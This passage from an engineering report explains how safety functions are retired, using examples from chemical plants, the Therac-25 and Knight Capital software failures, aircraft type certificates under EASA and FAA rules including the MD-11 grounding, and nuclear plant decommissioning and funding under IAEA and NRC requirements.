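For B, the owner should raise the pressure signal at the sensor and confirm that the valve closes. The owner should also cut and then restore the electricity and the compressed air during the tests, since a crew that removes A's cables may have changed how B gets its power.

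Most of these tests confirm that the remaining functions still work, but some should confirm that the removed function no longer runs. IEC 61511 requires software validation to show that the software does not endanger safety by running functions not in the specification. Once the owner deletes A's level trip from the specification, any leftover code for the trip is such a function.

### Full and partial removal

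Emerson describes total decommissioning as relatively straightforward, because shutting down the plant removes the process hazards. Workers may still face other dangers, such as unpleasant chemicals. Partial decommissioning takes more planning, because the crew has to remove the right parts and nothing else.

The analysis of a full removal rests on two claims, that the hazard has gone for good and that nothing else uses the safety system. Evidence for the first might be an empty vessel and a cut and sealed feed pipe. Evidence for the second comes from tracing shared parts and identifying neighbouring systems. If both claims hold, there is no PFD to calculate for the end state.

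In a partial removal, the hazard remains for at least some equipment, so all six steps apply in full. Sometimes the owner removes a function because the process has changed. One of Emerson's examples is a switch to a less hazardous additive. The removal is then safe only while the plant keeps using the new additive. If the plant goes back to the old additive years later because it is cheaper, the plant needs the function again, and whoever makes that decision has to know that the function once existed.

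Closing A looks like a full removal to A's staff and a partial removal to B's staff. The owner can avoid this confusion by first giving B its own trip and validating it. A's system then serves only A, so the crew can remove all of it once A's hazard has gone.

### Therac-25: a successor without the old protection

A company can also lose protection by leaving it out of the next design, as Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) did with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine it began selling in late 1982. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the history from lawsuits and regulators' files. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the electron beam, as well as mechanical interlocks, which stop a machine from running in an unsafe state. AECL decided not to repeat all of this hardware in the Therac-25 and relied more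 on software, some of which came from the Therac-20.

Hospitals installed eleven Therac-25s. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and some died. In the two accidents at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, the operator entered a treatment, moved the cursor back up to change the beam's type or energy, and finished within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The software set the beam without registering the change, but a separate routine registered it and moved the turntable to match. Apparently nothing in the software checked that the beam and turntable agreed.

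The Therac-20 had the same bug. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class started using the machine, sometimes three times a week. After the Tyler accidents, the school's physicist, Frank Borger, found that the students were triggering the bug by editing the settings in unusual ways. The protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on, so no one there was harmed. In functional safety terms, each blown fuse was a demand on the hardware, which had been meeting these demands for years without anyone knowing what they were. A count of demands might have shown AECL that it still needed the hardware, but only if hospitals had reported their blown fuses and someone had asked about the cause.

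After replacing hardware with software, AECL carried out a safety analysis in March 1983. It drew a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. The analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, but Leveson and Turner found no justification for the figure.

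After the accidents, AECL agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration to make more than twenty changes. AECL's first plan already included a circuit to shut off the beam independently of the software.

Anyone who replaces an old system risks losing a safeguard it had, as happened with the Therac-25. That is not strictly a decommissioning case, since nobody took an interlock off a working machine. Leveson and Turner also warn against blaming any accident on a single cause, and they criticise AECL's software practices and its slow response. They recommend recording the reasons for design decisions so that later changes do not undo them by accident, which would help with decommissioning too.

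Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, found that engineers still often replace hardware interlocks with software. Leveson also objects to calculated risk figures for systems that contain software. In every software-related accident Leveson had investigated or read about over thirty years, someone had used a probability to persuade decision makers that the accident could not happen. Leveson prefers the approach of the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence and does not allow predicted probabilities.

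That objection also applies to the calculation for A and B. Test records for sensors and valves can support a PFD of 0.005, but only for the kinds of failure the tests can find. If B's new trip depends on new software, the calculation shows how much B will rely on that software, but the owner needs other evidence that the software is good enough.

### Knight Capital: a retired function left in place

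Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, made the opposite mistake in 2012, when a function it had stopped using nine years earlier started running again. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router received customers' orders and sent them to the market as smaller ones. One of its functions, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg could still run, but it would keep sending small orders after the customer's order had been filled.

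In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. From 27 July its technicians installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

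On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of small ones, and in about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in more than 397 million shares. It lost over $460 million.

During those 45 minutes, the staff tried to fix the problem by uninstalling the new code from the seven servers that were working. Flagged orders kept arriving, and those servers then ran Power Peg too. Uninstalling the new code was itself a removal, and the staff did it in a hurry without knowing that the code had kept Power Peg from running.

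From about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

The SEC also faulted Knight for having no adequate check on the orders leaving the router and no automatic stop when the firm's exposure passed a limit. Either safeguard might have kept the loss much smaller. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under its rule on brokers' access to the market. The router was not a safety system and nobody was hurt, but a safety controller could fail in much the same way, because old code left in it, like an abandoned radioactive source, can become dangerous when someone disturbs it.

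### Deleting dead code, and deleting too much

Dead code is code that a system no longer needs. Programmers often leave it in case someone wants it later, and either mark it so that the computer ignores it or make the program jump past it. Emerson calls this a common mistake in safety systems and advises removing the code completely. Dead code makes audits harder, takes up memory and perhaps processor time, and gives the system more ways to go wrong.

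Knight's experience also weakens the argument for keeping code in case someone needs it. Power Peg stayed on the servers for nine years, but it stopped working properly after the 2005 change, and nobody knew because nobody had tested it. An owner who may want a function back can keep a copy outside the controller and test it fully before using it again. Commented-out code is less dangerous than code that the program jumps past, because a programmer has to edit it before it can run, whereas setting a flag was enough to run Power Peg.

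Emerson also warns against dummy inputs. Suppose the program closes a valve only when two sensors both read high, and the owner removes one of them. A programmer could leave the logic as it is and store a fixed "high" in memory in place of the missing sensor's reading. The program would still close the valve when the remaining sensor read high, but if someone reset the stored value, it would never close the valve again. It is safer to rewrite the logic for one sensor.

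Deleting too much can be just as dangerous. The part of A's program that handles its pressure trip may also convert the sensor's raw signal into a pressure reading. If B's protection uses that reading and an engineer deletes the whole section, B's trip may receive a reading of zero and never close the valve. At Knight, the 2005 change let another application use Power Peg's counter, so later deleting everything that had once belonged to Power Peg could have broken that application.

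Good records are the main protection against this. Without them, engineers have to work out what each line does, or guess. Emerson says its product keeps each safety function in a separate software module, so that an owner can remove one without affecting the others. That would help with the code, but two functions in separate modules can still share a sensor or a valve.

Before deleting anything, engineers need to search for every other part of the program that uses it. Afterwards, a second person should check every controller. The SEC thought such a check could have prevented Knight's loss. It also makes sense to try the old trigger on each machine and confirm that nothing happens. If Knight had sent each of its eight servers a flagged order in a test that could not reach the market, it would probably have found the one its technician had missed.

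## How an aircraft type is retired

Several parties share decisions about retiring aircraft, whereas the owner of a chemical plant can decide to scrap a vessel and then do the work. A manufacturer designs an aircraft type, airlines in many countries fly it, and an aviation authority approves the design by issuing a type certificate. The certificate holder, usually the manufacturer, is responsible for the design's safety. Each individual aircraft also needs a certificate of airworthiness from the country that registers it.

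People may mean any of three events when they talk about the end of an aircraft type:

| Event | Who decides | Effect on other operators |
|---|---|---|
| An airline retires its fleet | The airline | They can fly on, but fewer aircraft share the cost of support |
| The maker cuts its support, such as spare parts and engineering help | The maker | They can fly on, but maintenance gets harder and more expensive |
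| The type certificate becomes invalid | The holder, by surrendering it, or the authority, by revoking it | In the EU, aircraft of that type lose their certificates of airworthiness |

These events can happen decades apart. One airline may replace a type to save fuel while others keep flying it for another twenty years. Only the loss of the type certificate can permanently stop all operators from flying the type at once.

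### What the certificate holder owes while aircraft fly

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves aircraft designs for the EU. A work instruction for its own staff, EASA's *Transfer, surrender, limitation, suspension and revocation of a product related certificate* (2025), lists the holder's duties under EU rules. These are the main ones:

- Occurrence reporting: the holder collects and investigates reports of faults, and tells EASA about any that may make the aircraft unsafe.
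- Corrective action: if EASA finds an unsafe condition, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to operators. The holder has to work out the repair or inspection and give operators the instructions for it.
- Records: the holder keeps the drawings, test results and other design data.
- Manuals: the holder keeps the flight and maintenance manuals up to date and supplies them to operators.
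- Structural integrity: for aeroplane structures, the holder has to make sure that the design stays sound as aircraft age.

Occurrence reporting is especially valuable because a single airline sees so little of the fleet. Suppose a certain bearing breaks ten times in fifteen years across all the airlines that fly a type. An airline with a small share of the fleet might see one failure and put it down to bad luck. The holder can see all ten if the airlines report them.

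EASA's list does not include making spare parts, so a maker can cut its commercial support while keeping the certificate and the duties that come with it.

### How a holder surrenders a type certificate

Only the holder can surrender a certificate, and doing so ends both its privileges and its obligations. EASA gives bankruptcy, insolvency and the absence of any aircraft still in service as possible reasons. The work instruction sets out these steps:

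1. The holder sends EASA a signed letter that identifies the certificate and proposes a date. If aircraft are still in service, the letter must include a legal statement listing the known civil operators, both in EASA's member states and elsewhere.
2. The EASA manager responsible for the type reviews the fleet that may still be flying. If the manager cannot rule out that some aircraft are in service, EASA should warn the holder about the consequences, including the loss of certificates of airworthiness.
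3. EASA publishes a notice on its website and invites comments. The notice has to mention that the holder could transfer the certificate to someone else instead.
4. At least 15 working days after the announcement, the surrender takes effect, unless EASA has published a correction in the meantime.
5. EASA marks the type's data sheet, the public summary of the approved design, as "Surrendered", for example with a watermark on every page.
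6. EASA notifies all member states of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation.

The notice must also explain what will happen to the certificates of individual aircraft. Operators get more warning than the functional safety standards require, since those set no notice period. But an airline could not replace a fleet in 15 working days, and might struggle even to find aircraft to lease.

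The process has two other weaknesses. EASA's staff receive a list of known operators, but no step requires them to write to those operators. The process also has no step at which EASA can refuse the surrender. The agency can warn the holder and look for someone to take over, but it cannot make a bankrupt company keep supporting an aircraft.

EASA can also take a certificate away if the holder no longer meets the requirements, if it needs to prevent a credible threat to safety, or if the holder does not pay its fees. It normally sends a warning letter first and gives the holder a chance to fix the problem. Staff should choose the mildest measure that deals with the risk: a limitation, which invalidates part of the certificate; a suspension, which is temporary; or a revocation, which is permanent.

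### Orphan aircraft, engines and modifications

An orphan design is one still in use that no certificate holder supports any longer. The consequences depend on what has become an orphan:

| Orphan | Aircraft already flying | What has to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft type | They lose their certificates of airworthiness | Production, new registrations and moves between national registers |
| Engine or propeller type | They can keep flying if the aircraft's own certificate holder takes care of the engine or propeller | Production and further installations |
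| Modification | They can keep flying with the modification in place | Production of new parts and further installations |

An orphan aircraft can fly again only with a permit to fly. EASA approves the conditions for one in exceptional cases, after a cautious assessment that includes the risk to the agency itself. These permits are for non-commercial flying, mainly in simpler aircraft, so an airline could not use one to carry passengers or cargo. The owner of a small vintage aeroplane might get one.

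EASA's public guidance is stricter than its instruction to staff. In an answer last updated in January 2024, EASA told owners that aircraft orphaned in the future "will no longer be allowed to be operated", and it did not mention a permit. For an airliner, the guidance and the instruction have the same practical result.

The danger from an orphan engine is less obvious because the airline may have no dealings with the company that designed it. EASA writes to the holder of the aircraft's type certificate, who must confirm that the aircraft and its engines remain airworthy. Fault reporting from operators to the holder, and from the holder to EASA, must also be adequate. If the holder cannot give this assurance, or EASA doubts its technical competence, EASA should revoke the aircraft's own type certificate. An engine maker's bankruptcy could therefore ground an aircraft whose manufacturer is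 still in business. EASA revised its instruction in August 2025 to clarify this.

Losing the designer of a modification has less effect than losing the designer of the aircraft. Suppose a small company designs a satellite antenna for an airliner, gets it approved and later goes out of business. Airlines can keep the antennas they have and maintain them using the existing instructions. But if cracks appear around the mounting, nobody may be available to design a repair. EASA still monitors fault reports and can issue an airworthiness directive, but it may have to order airlines to remove the antenna.

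EASA could also once write a set of technical conditions for an orphan type, which allowed its aircraft to fly with a restricted certificate of airworthiness. The EU's aviation law of July 2018 stopped recognising these conditions as an approval of an aircraft's design. EASA's *Specific Airworthiness Specifications* explains that the agency no longer issues them, but that those it issued until September 2018 remain valid, along with the certificates that rely on them. EASA's public answer sets the cut-off for becoming an orphan at 24 July 2018. An aircraft whose manufacturer closed in 2017 may therefore still be able to fly under these conditions, while one in equally good condition whose manufacturer closed in 2019 cannot.

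### Why EASA prefers a transfer

If an orphan design is still in operation, EASA prefers to transfer the certificate to a new holder. The aircraft can then keep flying, and the new holder can investigate faults and design repairs. EASA can still turn a surrender into a transfer, but it cannot reverse a revocation. It therefore advises its staff to think carefully before revoking a suspended certificate, and to do so only if nobody applies to take it over within a reasonable time.

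The new holder becomes responsible for every aircraft ever built under the certificate. EASA first checks that the company can do this, usually by confirming that it is an approved design organisation. EASA then checks that the old holder has handed over the design data, the evidence that the design met the rules, the manuals, and a summary of the type's service history. The new holder must also take over any safety problem still under investigation.

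A transfer is much harder after a bankruptcy, because the only person left to speak for the old holder may be a legal administrator who cannot answer technical questions. EASA may then rely on the new holder to assess whether the surviving records are sufficient. This is a reasonable compromise, but a new holder who has never seen the complete records may not notice gaps.

On 1 December 2026, Airliner World (2026) reported that the aircraft maker Britten-Norman had gone into administration. Its designs need not become orphans, since an administrator can sell type certificates along with the rest of a business, but a buyer would have to be able to take on the certificate holder's duties.

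### How the American rules differ

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also allows a holder to surrender a type certificate. The main difference is that the standard certificate of airworthiness of an aircraft already flying does not depend on anyone still supporting the design. Under section 21.181 of the federal aviation regulations, it generally stays in effect as long as the aircraft is on the US register and its owner maintains it according to the rules. Many old light aircraft in the United States fly legally decades after their makers closed.

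American law also lets the FAA release engineering data to someone who wants to keep an aircraft airworthy if the certificate has been inactive for at least three years, the FAA cannot find the owner after a diligent search, and the release would improve safety. The FAA can shorten the three-year period to deal with an unsafe condition.

Transfers are simpler too. If the certificate stays in the United States, section 21.47 requires the holder to notify the FAA in writing beforehand. Unlike EASA's rules, it does not require the new holder to prove its capability first.

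European rules make continuing support a condition of flying, whereas American rules rely more on the owner and the mechanic. The American approach seems sensible for a two-seat aeroplane with a well-understood engine, because a competent mechanic can deal with most faults. The argument is weaker for a large airliner. Its owner might be free to fly it after the type has lost its certificate holder, but if a serious defect were found, the FAA could ground the type and there might be nobody to design a remedy.

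### Concorde and the cost of support

Concorde, the supersonic airliner that British and French companies developed in the 1960s, is the best-known case of an aircraft type retired partly because of support costs. British Airways had seven and Air France had five. On 10 April 2003, both airlines announced that they would stop flying it that year.

Mike Bannister, who ran Concorde operations at British Airways, described a meeting between the two airlines and Airbus, the successor to Concorde's makers. According to FlightGlobal, Airbus forecast that maintenance over the next few years would cost £40 million more than the airlines had projected. Air France said its maintenance costs had risen by 72%. Part of the reason was the price of fitting new mandatory equipment to so few aircraft. A secure cockpit door cost as little as $25,000 for a Boeing, but $300,000 for a Concorde.

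If the £40 million covered both fleets, it came to about £3.3 million for each of the twelve aircraft. Spread over a fleet of 1,200, the same sum would have been about £33,000 each. Much of the cost of supporting a type is probably engineering work that has to be done once, whatever the fleet size. One airline's decision to retire a type can therefore affect another's. If Air France had stopped alone, British Airways might have had to pay for the shared work by itself.

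Rod Eddington, British Airways' chief executive in 2003, later gave a different figure. In an interview for *Concorde decision was the right one, says former BA boss* (Creedy, 2018), he recalled that Airbus's recommendations added £20 million to a maintenance programme already worth more than £50 million. The £20 million may have been British Airways' share or covered a shorter period. The £40 million figure has the advantage of coming from a report published at the time.

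The airlines were short of passengers as well as facing higher costs. Air France's Concordes had been about half full, but this fell to 20% after the war in Iraq began. On the day British Airways announced the retirement, one of its Concorde flights carried 20 passengers, according to Creedy. The aircraft had about 100 seats. *End of an era* (Woodman, 2003) reports the airline's statement that the extra maintenance was not worth paying for while revenue was falling. Full flights might have covered the cost. British Airways expected to write off £84 million because of the retirement.

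The documented order of events in Concorde's retirement is a high estimate for the cost of support, then a decision by the airlines, and then the last flights. Some later accounts say Airbus forced the airlines to stop by withdrawing the type certificate, but the reports from 2003 do not support this. Neither FlightGlobal nor Woodman mentions the certificate, and Airbus's chief executive, Noël Forgeard, promised to support the aircraft until the very last flight. British Airways went on selling tickets until 24 October 2003, more than six months after the retirement announcement, which it could hardly have done without a valid approval. Airbus may have given up the certificate afterwards, or the airlines may have expected it to.

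The certificate would have mattered more if another airline had taken over the aircraft. Richard Branson, the chairman of Virgin Atlantic, suggested that his airline might ask for British Airways' Concordes at £1 each, the price he said British Airways had paid. Eddington ruled out a sale to another company. Even at that price, Virgin would have needed Airbus or another capable company to look after the design, and it would have had fewer aircraft to spread the cost across.

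### The MD-11: a grounding and three decisions

The MD-11 is a three-engined jet that now flies only as a freighter. Boeing has been responsible for it since taking over the original maker, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997. On 4 November 2025, an MD-11 belonging to the parcel company UPS lost its left engine and the pylon that held it to the wing during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky. The aircraft crashed, killing the three pilots and twelve people on the ground.

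National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigators traced the failure to a bearing in the engine mount, and Boeing had known for years that this bearing could break. In 2008 Boeing wrote to operators about fractures, but judged that they did not threaten flight safety. In 2011 it revised the letter to add information about a redesigned bearing. The letter recommended the new bearing but did not require operators to install it, as an airworthiness directive would have. UPS reviewed both versions of the letter and decided that it did not need to do anything further, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Says UPS Didn’t Act After 2011 Boeing Letter on Defect* (2026).

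Occurrence reporting did not work well either. The NTSB's investigation found ten more bearing failures in service (Aviation Week), but the FAA had received formal reports of only four of them (STAT Times). At a hearing in May 2026, Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged that they had not realised a failed bearing could cause the lugs, the metal fittings that secure the engine to the wing, to break. *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed* (Funk, 2026) quotes a former crash investigator who thinks that Boeing, UPS, the FAA and a maintenance company all played some part. The NTSB's final report may not appear until early 2027, but the case is a warning that a valid certificate and a large, solvent holder do not guarantee that someone will recognise a dangerous pattern.

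The FAA grounded the MD-11 on 8 November 2025, four days after the crash. On 14 November it extended the order to the DC-10 and MD-10, older types with a similar engine mount. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) estimates that the order affected 167 aircraft on the US register. The order prohibited flight until the operator had inspected the aircraft and made any necessary corrections using an FAA-approved method.

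Airlines then had to wait about six months for such a method. Boeing developed one, which the FAA approved in May 2026. It included a redesigned bearing and more frequent inspections, according to CAPA's *Western Global Airlines to resume operations with MD-11F aircraft*. The type certificate was still valid, so once an airline had done the work, its aircraft could fly again. If the MD-11 had been an orphan, no certificate holder would have existed to design the remedy, and the grounding might well have been permanent.

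Three cargo airlines flew the type before the grounding, and each made a different decision:

| Airline | MD-11 freighters | What the airline did |
|---|---|---|
| UPS | 26 | Retired all of them by the end of 2025 |
| FedEx | 28 or 29 | Resumed flights on 10 May 2026 and plans to retire the type by 2032 |
| Western Global | 14 | Resumed flights with one aircraft in May 2026 |

UPS retired its MD-11s rather than wait for the new bearing. It had already been planning to modernise its fleet, and it reported an after-tax charge of $137 million for writing off the aircraft in its results for the last quarter of 2025 (UPS, 2026). It is replacing them with Boeing 767 freighters. Air Cargo News reports that fifteen are due in 2026 and three in 2027.

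FedEx decided the repairs were worthwhile, although AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations* put the possible cost of the grounding to the company at up to $175 million. Western Global, which depended on the MD-11 for most of its fleet, furloughed pilots within weeks of the grounding. When the airline began flying again in May, its other thirteen MD-11s were still inactive, according to ch-aviation.

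At the beginning of December 2026, FedEx was using 24 of its MD-11s, whose average age is 33 years, according to the German report *FedEx bestellt Boeing 777F und 777-8F* (2026). That report lists 28 MD-11s in total, while BNN Bloomberg's *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026) lists 29. In late November, one of the MD-11s overran the runway at Miami, and the NTSB is investigating. About a week later, FedEx announced that it had ordered sixteen Boeing 777 freighters. Eight are the current model, due through 2029, and eight are a new model that regulators have not yet certified, due between 2032 and 2034.

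FedEx is thus allowing about six years to retire about two dozen aircraft, and the last of the new ones will arrive after the old ones are due to leave. This suggests that an operator could do little with the 15 working days' notice that EASA requires for a surrender.

### The limit of validity

In the United States, the makers of large airliners also set a retirement point in advance, called the limit of validity. It is the number of flights, flight hours or both for which the maker has shown that the structure will not develop widespread fatigue damage, in which many small cracks grow at the same time until the structure is no longer strong enough. Inspectors may miss such short cracks, and a fuselage that could survive one long crack may fail when a row of short ones joins up.

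In April 1988, about 18 feet of the cabin's upper skin and structure tore away from an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The aircraft had made 89,680 flights, many of them short hops between the Hawaiian islands, and pressurising the cabin had stretched the fuselage slightly each time. Small cracks along a line of rivets had joined, causing the failure. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the aircraft.

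The FAA's rule on the limit of validity took effect in January 2011. It mainly covers turbine-powered airliners and freighters with a maximum take-off weight above 75,000 pounds, or about 34 tonnes. The manufacturer sets the limit using calculations, fatigue tests, evidence from aircraft in service and sometimes the dismantling of old aircraft. In a full-scale fatigue test, machines repeatedly apply simulated flight loads to a complete airframe. The test has to run well past the intended limit because some aircraft will crack sooner than the test airframe.

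Suppose the test airframe goes through 120,000 simulated flights without widespread damage and the maker allows a safety factor of two. Then

limit of validity = 120,000 ÷ 2 = 60,000 flights.

An aircraft that makes 2,000 short flights a year would reach this limit after 30 years. One that makes 600 long flights a year would take 100 years, so a limit on flight hours or the cost of fuel would probably end its service first. The limit applies to each aircraft separately, so one aircraft can be much closer to it than another of the same age.

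Some parts may start to crack well before the limit. For these, the maker sets a point at which inspections must begin. If inspections will not be enough, the maker also sets a point by which the operator must reinforce or replace the part. Airlines must include the limit in their maintenance programmes and may not fly an aircraft beyond it. Anyone may apply to the FAA for an extension, but must provide evidence that the structure will stay sound for longer.

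Unlike a surrender, the limit gives an airline decades of notice, and it does not depend on whether the maker is still in business. But it covers only widespread cracking. The damage in the Louisville accident began in a single bearing, so the limit would probably not have prevented the accident.

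## How a nuclear plant is decommissioned

A nuclear reactor stays dangerous after it permanently stops producing electricity, so its owner has to keep safety systems running and keep reporting to a regulator, sometimes for decades. By contrast, an aircraft that has reached its limit of validity can be stored in a desert for years without endangering anyone.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets the main international standards, defines decommissioning as the administrative and technical actions that allow a regulator to lift some or all of its controls on a facility. The regulator decides when a nuclear plant's decommissioning is finished, whereas under IEC 61508 that decision is largely the owner's.

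### Why shutdown does not end the hazard

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Control rods can stop this within seconds, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat, called decay heat. It starts at about 6.5% of the reactor's full heat output and falls to about 0.5% after a day. In a reactor that produces 2,500 megawatts of heat, that is a drop from about 160 megawatts to about 12. Without cooling, the fuel would melt. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, the three running reactors shut down correctly when an earthquake struck, but the tsunami then knocked out power to their cooling systems and the fuel melted.

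Operators move used fuel into a deep pool of water, usually for several years, and then into sealed, air-cooled casks. The fuel holds nearly all of the plant's radioactivity, but the radioactivity left in the plant can still harm people. Neutrons from the core have made the surrounding steel and concrete radioactive, and cooling water has carried radioactive particles into pipes, tanks and sometimes the soil.

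Dismantling also creates new hazards. Cutting up a pipe can release radioactive dust, and cleaning one produces more radioactive waste. Crews work much closer to radioactive parts than the operators did, and in old buildings they may find asbestos.

The owner therefore needs a safety assessment to decide which safety functions can stop. A system that floods the core with water in an emergency is no longer needed once the fuel has left the reactor for good. Ventilation and fire protection may have to stay. The IAEA expects some decommissioning projects to need new safety functions, such as filtering the air around a cutting area. The assessment must also cover the rest of the site. If two reactors share systems, the owner may have to wait for the second to close before dismantling the first, much as unit B depended on unit A's valve in the earlier chemical plant example.

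### What the IAEA expects

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets out the basic requirements for decommissioning in GSR Part 6. Its safety guide SSG-47 explains how to apply them to power plants, research reactors and other nuclear fuel facilities. The IAEA generally cannot impose either document on a country, but national regulators use them when writing their own rules.

Planning for decommissioning begins at the design stage, when it can still influence the design, and the owner has to submit an initial decommissioning plan with the application for an operating licence. The IAEA recommends hatches and large doors for removing components, as few buried pipes as possible, and materials that neutrons do not easily make radioactive. It also recommends keeping samples of the clean concrete and steel. Decades later, these help distinguish radioactivity that the plant added from what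 was in the materials naturally.

The owner updates the plan throughout the plant's life, typically every five years under GSR Part 6. Before dismantling begins, the owner has to prepare a detailed final plan for the regulator's approval, and interested parties must have a chance to comment on it.

The owner also has to arrange funding for decommissioning before getting a licence to operate. The first cost estimate is necessarily rough and becomes more precise as the plan does. Someone independent of the owner should help prepare or review the estimate. According to the IAEA, the funding arrangements should be able to withstand a change of government, the sale of the company, or changes at the bank that guarantees the money. Any company that takes over the plant needs enough money as well as technical expertise.

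Records matter because the people who dismantle a plant may never have seen it running. The guide recommends keeping copies of the most important records in more than one place. If the owner postpones dismantling, somebody should periodically check that the records are still safe and retrievable. During dismantling, the plant changes every week, so the team has to keep the drawings up to date.

How much the owner has to do depends on the size of the hazard. The IAEA calls this a graded approach. Security requirements, for example, normally decrease as the owner removes nuclear material from the site.

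In the United States, plant owners have had to ask for many such reductions one at a time, through licence amendments and exemptions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, has written a text for a final rule that would put many of them into the regulations, in four levels:

1. The reactor has closed permanently and all the fuel is out of its vessel.
2. The fuel has cooled enough that, if the pool lost its water, staff would have at least ten hours before the fuel could ignite.
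3. All the fuel is in dry casks.
4. All the fuel has left the site.

At each successive level, the owner would have fewer duties in areas such as emergency planning and security. The levels depend mainly on where the fuel is and how hot it can get, so an owner who took longer to empty the spent fuel pool would have to keep stricter protection for longer.

### Immediate dismantling, deferred dismantling and entombment

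An owner can dismantle a nuclear plant soon after closure, store it safely and dismantle it later, or entomb it by encasing all or part of it in a long-lasting material such as concrete. In the United States, these strategies are called DECON, SAFSTOR and ENTOMB.

| Strategy | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate dismantling | Experienced staff are still there, and cranes and ventilation still work | Radiation is higher, and the owner needs the money and a place for the waste now |
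| Deferred dismantling | Radiation falls, and the fund has time to grow | Staff leave, equipment ages, and a later generation has to finish the job |
| Entombment | Workers avoid much of the dismantling, and less waste has to travel | The site needs long-term monitoring, and radioactive material may leak |

The IAEA generally prefers immediate dismantling, mainly because waiting leaves the work to future generations. An owner who wants to wait has to justify the delay. The IAEA rejects entombment for planned decommissioning and accepts it only as a last resort after an accident. It also rejects leaving the plant as it is until the radioactivity decays.

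How much safer a plant becomes in storage depends on which radioactive materials it contains. Cobalt-60, a major source of radiation in reactor steel, loses half its activity every 5.3 years. After 50 years, the share left is

0.5^(50 ÷ 5.3) = 0.0014,

or about one part in 700. Caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years, so nearly a third of it would still be there. Waiting also brings smaller benefits as time goes on. Cobalt-60 loses about 93% of its activity in the first 20 years, so another 30 years of storage can remove only the last 7%.

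The financial argument for waiting is weaker than it looks. US rules let owners assume that a fund will earn up to 2% a year above inflation, and sometimes more. At 2%, $100 million would grow in 50 years to

$100 million × 1.02^50 = $269 million

in today's money. A fund that is too small for immediate dismantling may therefore appear large enough for deferred dismantling. But if the costs of labour and waste disposal also rise by 2% a year above inflation, the owner gains nothing by waiting. The IAEA does not generally accept a lack of money as a reason for delay at plants that planned properly from the start. It makes an exception for existing plants that really do not have enough, where waiting may be the only way to build up the fund.

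The US government entombed three small reactors in Nebraska, Ohio and Puerto Rico around 1970 and still has to monitor the sites. Power Magazine describes a fourth option from early American planning, in which the owner would keep the turbines and supply them with steam from a new source. The owner would still have to decommission the old reactor using one of the other three strategies.

### How American owners pay for decommissioning

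In the United States, the owner of a power reactor has to show that there will be enough money to decommission it. The NRC's *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*, section 50.75 of the federal nuclear regulations, sets a minimum amount. For a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, with a heat output of P megawatts between 1,200 and 3,400, the formula is

minimum = $(75 + 0.0088 × P) million, in January 1986 dollars.

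A reactor with a heat output of 2,700 megawatts would need $98.8 million. The owner then has to adjust this amount every year, using a multiplier that gives a weight of 65% to labour costs, 13% to energy and 22% to waste burial. Suppose that since 1986 labour costs had tripled, energy prices had doubled and burial charges had risen tenfold. Then

multiplier = 0.65 × 3 + 0.13 × 2 + 0.22 × 10 = 4.41,

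and the minimum would be about $436 million. Half of the multiplier in this example comes from burial charges, despite their weight of only 22%. The minimum also does not include the cost of managing used fuel or demolishing buildings that are not radioactive.

Many owners build up the money for decommissioning in a trust fund, which must be separate from the company's assets and outside its control. If the owner is not a regulated electric utility, the trustee may not invest the money in the owner's shares or bonds. These rules protect the money if the owner goes bankrupt. Bankruptcy is also how some aircraft designs become orphans. Owners may use other methods, such as insurance or a guarantee from a parent company, but these depend more on the guarantor staying solvent.

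Owners report on their decommissioning funding to the NRC at least every two years, and every year once closure is less than five years away. About five years before the expected closure, they submit a preliminary cost estimate. Until the licence ends, they have to keep records of spills, drawings of places where contamination may be out of reach, and the cost estimates.

### From closure to the end of the licence

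Section 50.82 of the regulations covers what happens after an owner decides to close a reactor. These are the main steps in eCFR's *Termination of license*, part of the US government's online edition of federal regulations, as it stood in July 2026:

| Step | Deadline or waiting period |
|---|---|
| The owner certifies the decision to close permanently | Within 30 days of the decision |
| The owner certifies that all fuel has permanently left the reactor vessel | Once it has done so |
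| The owner submits an activities report, with a schedule and a cost estimate | Before closure or within 2 years after it |
| Major dismantling may begin | 90 days after the NRC receives the activities report, if it also has both certifications |
| The owner submits a plan for ending the licence | At least 2 years before the licence is due to end |
| The owner completes decommissioning | Within 60 years of closure |

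Once the NRC has formally recorded both certifications, the licence no longer allows the owner to run the reactor or put fuel in it. The licence and the owner's duties continue.

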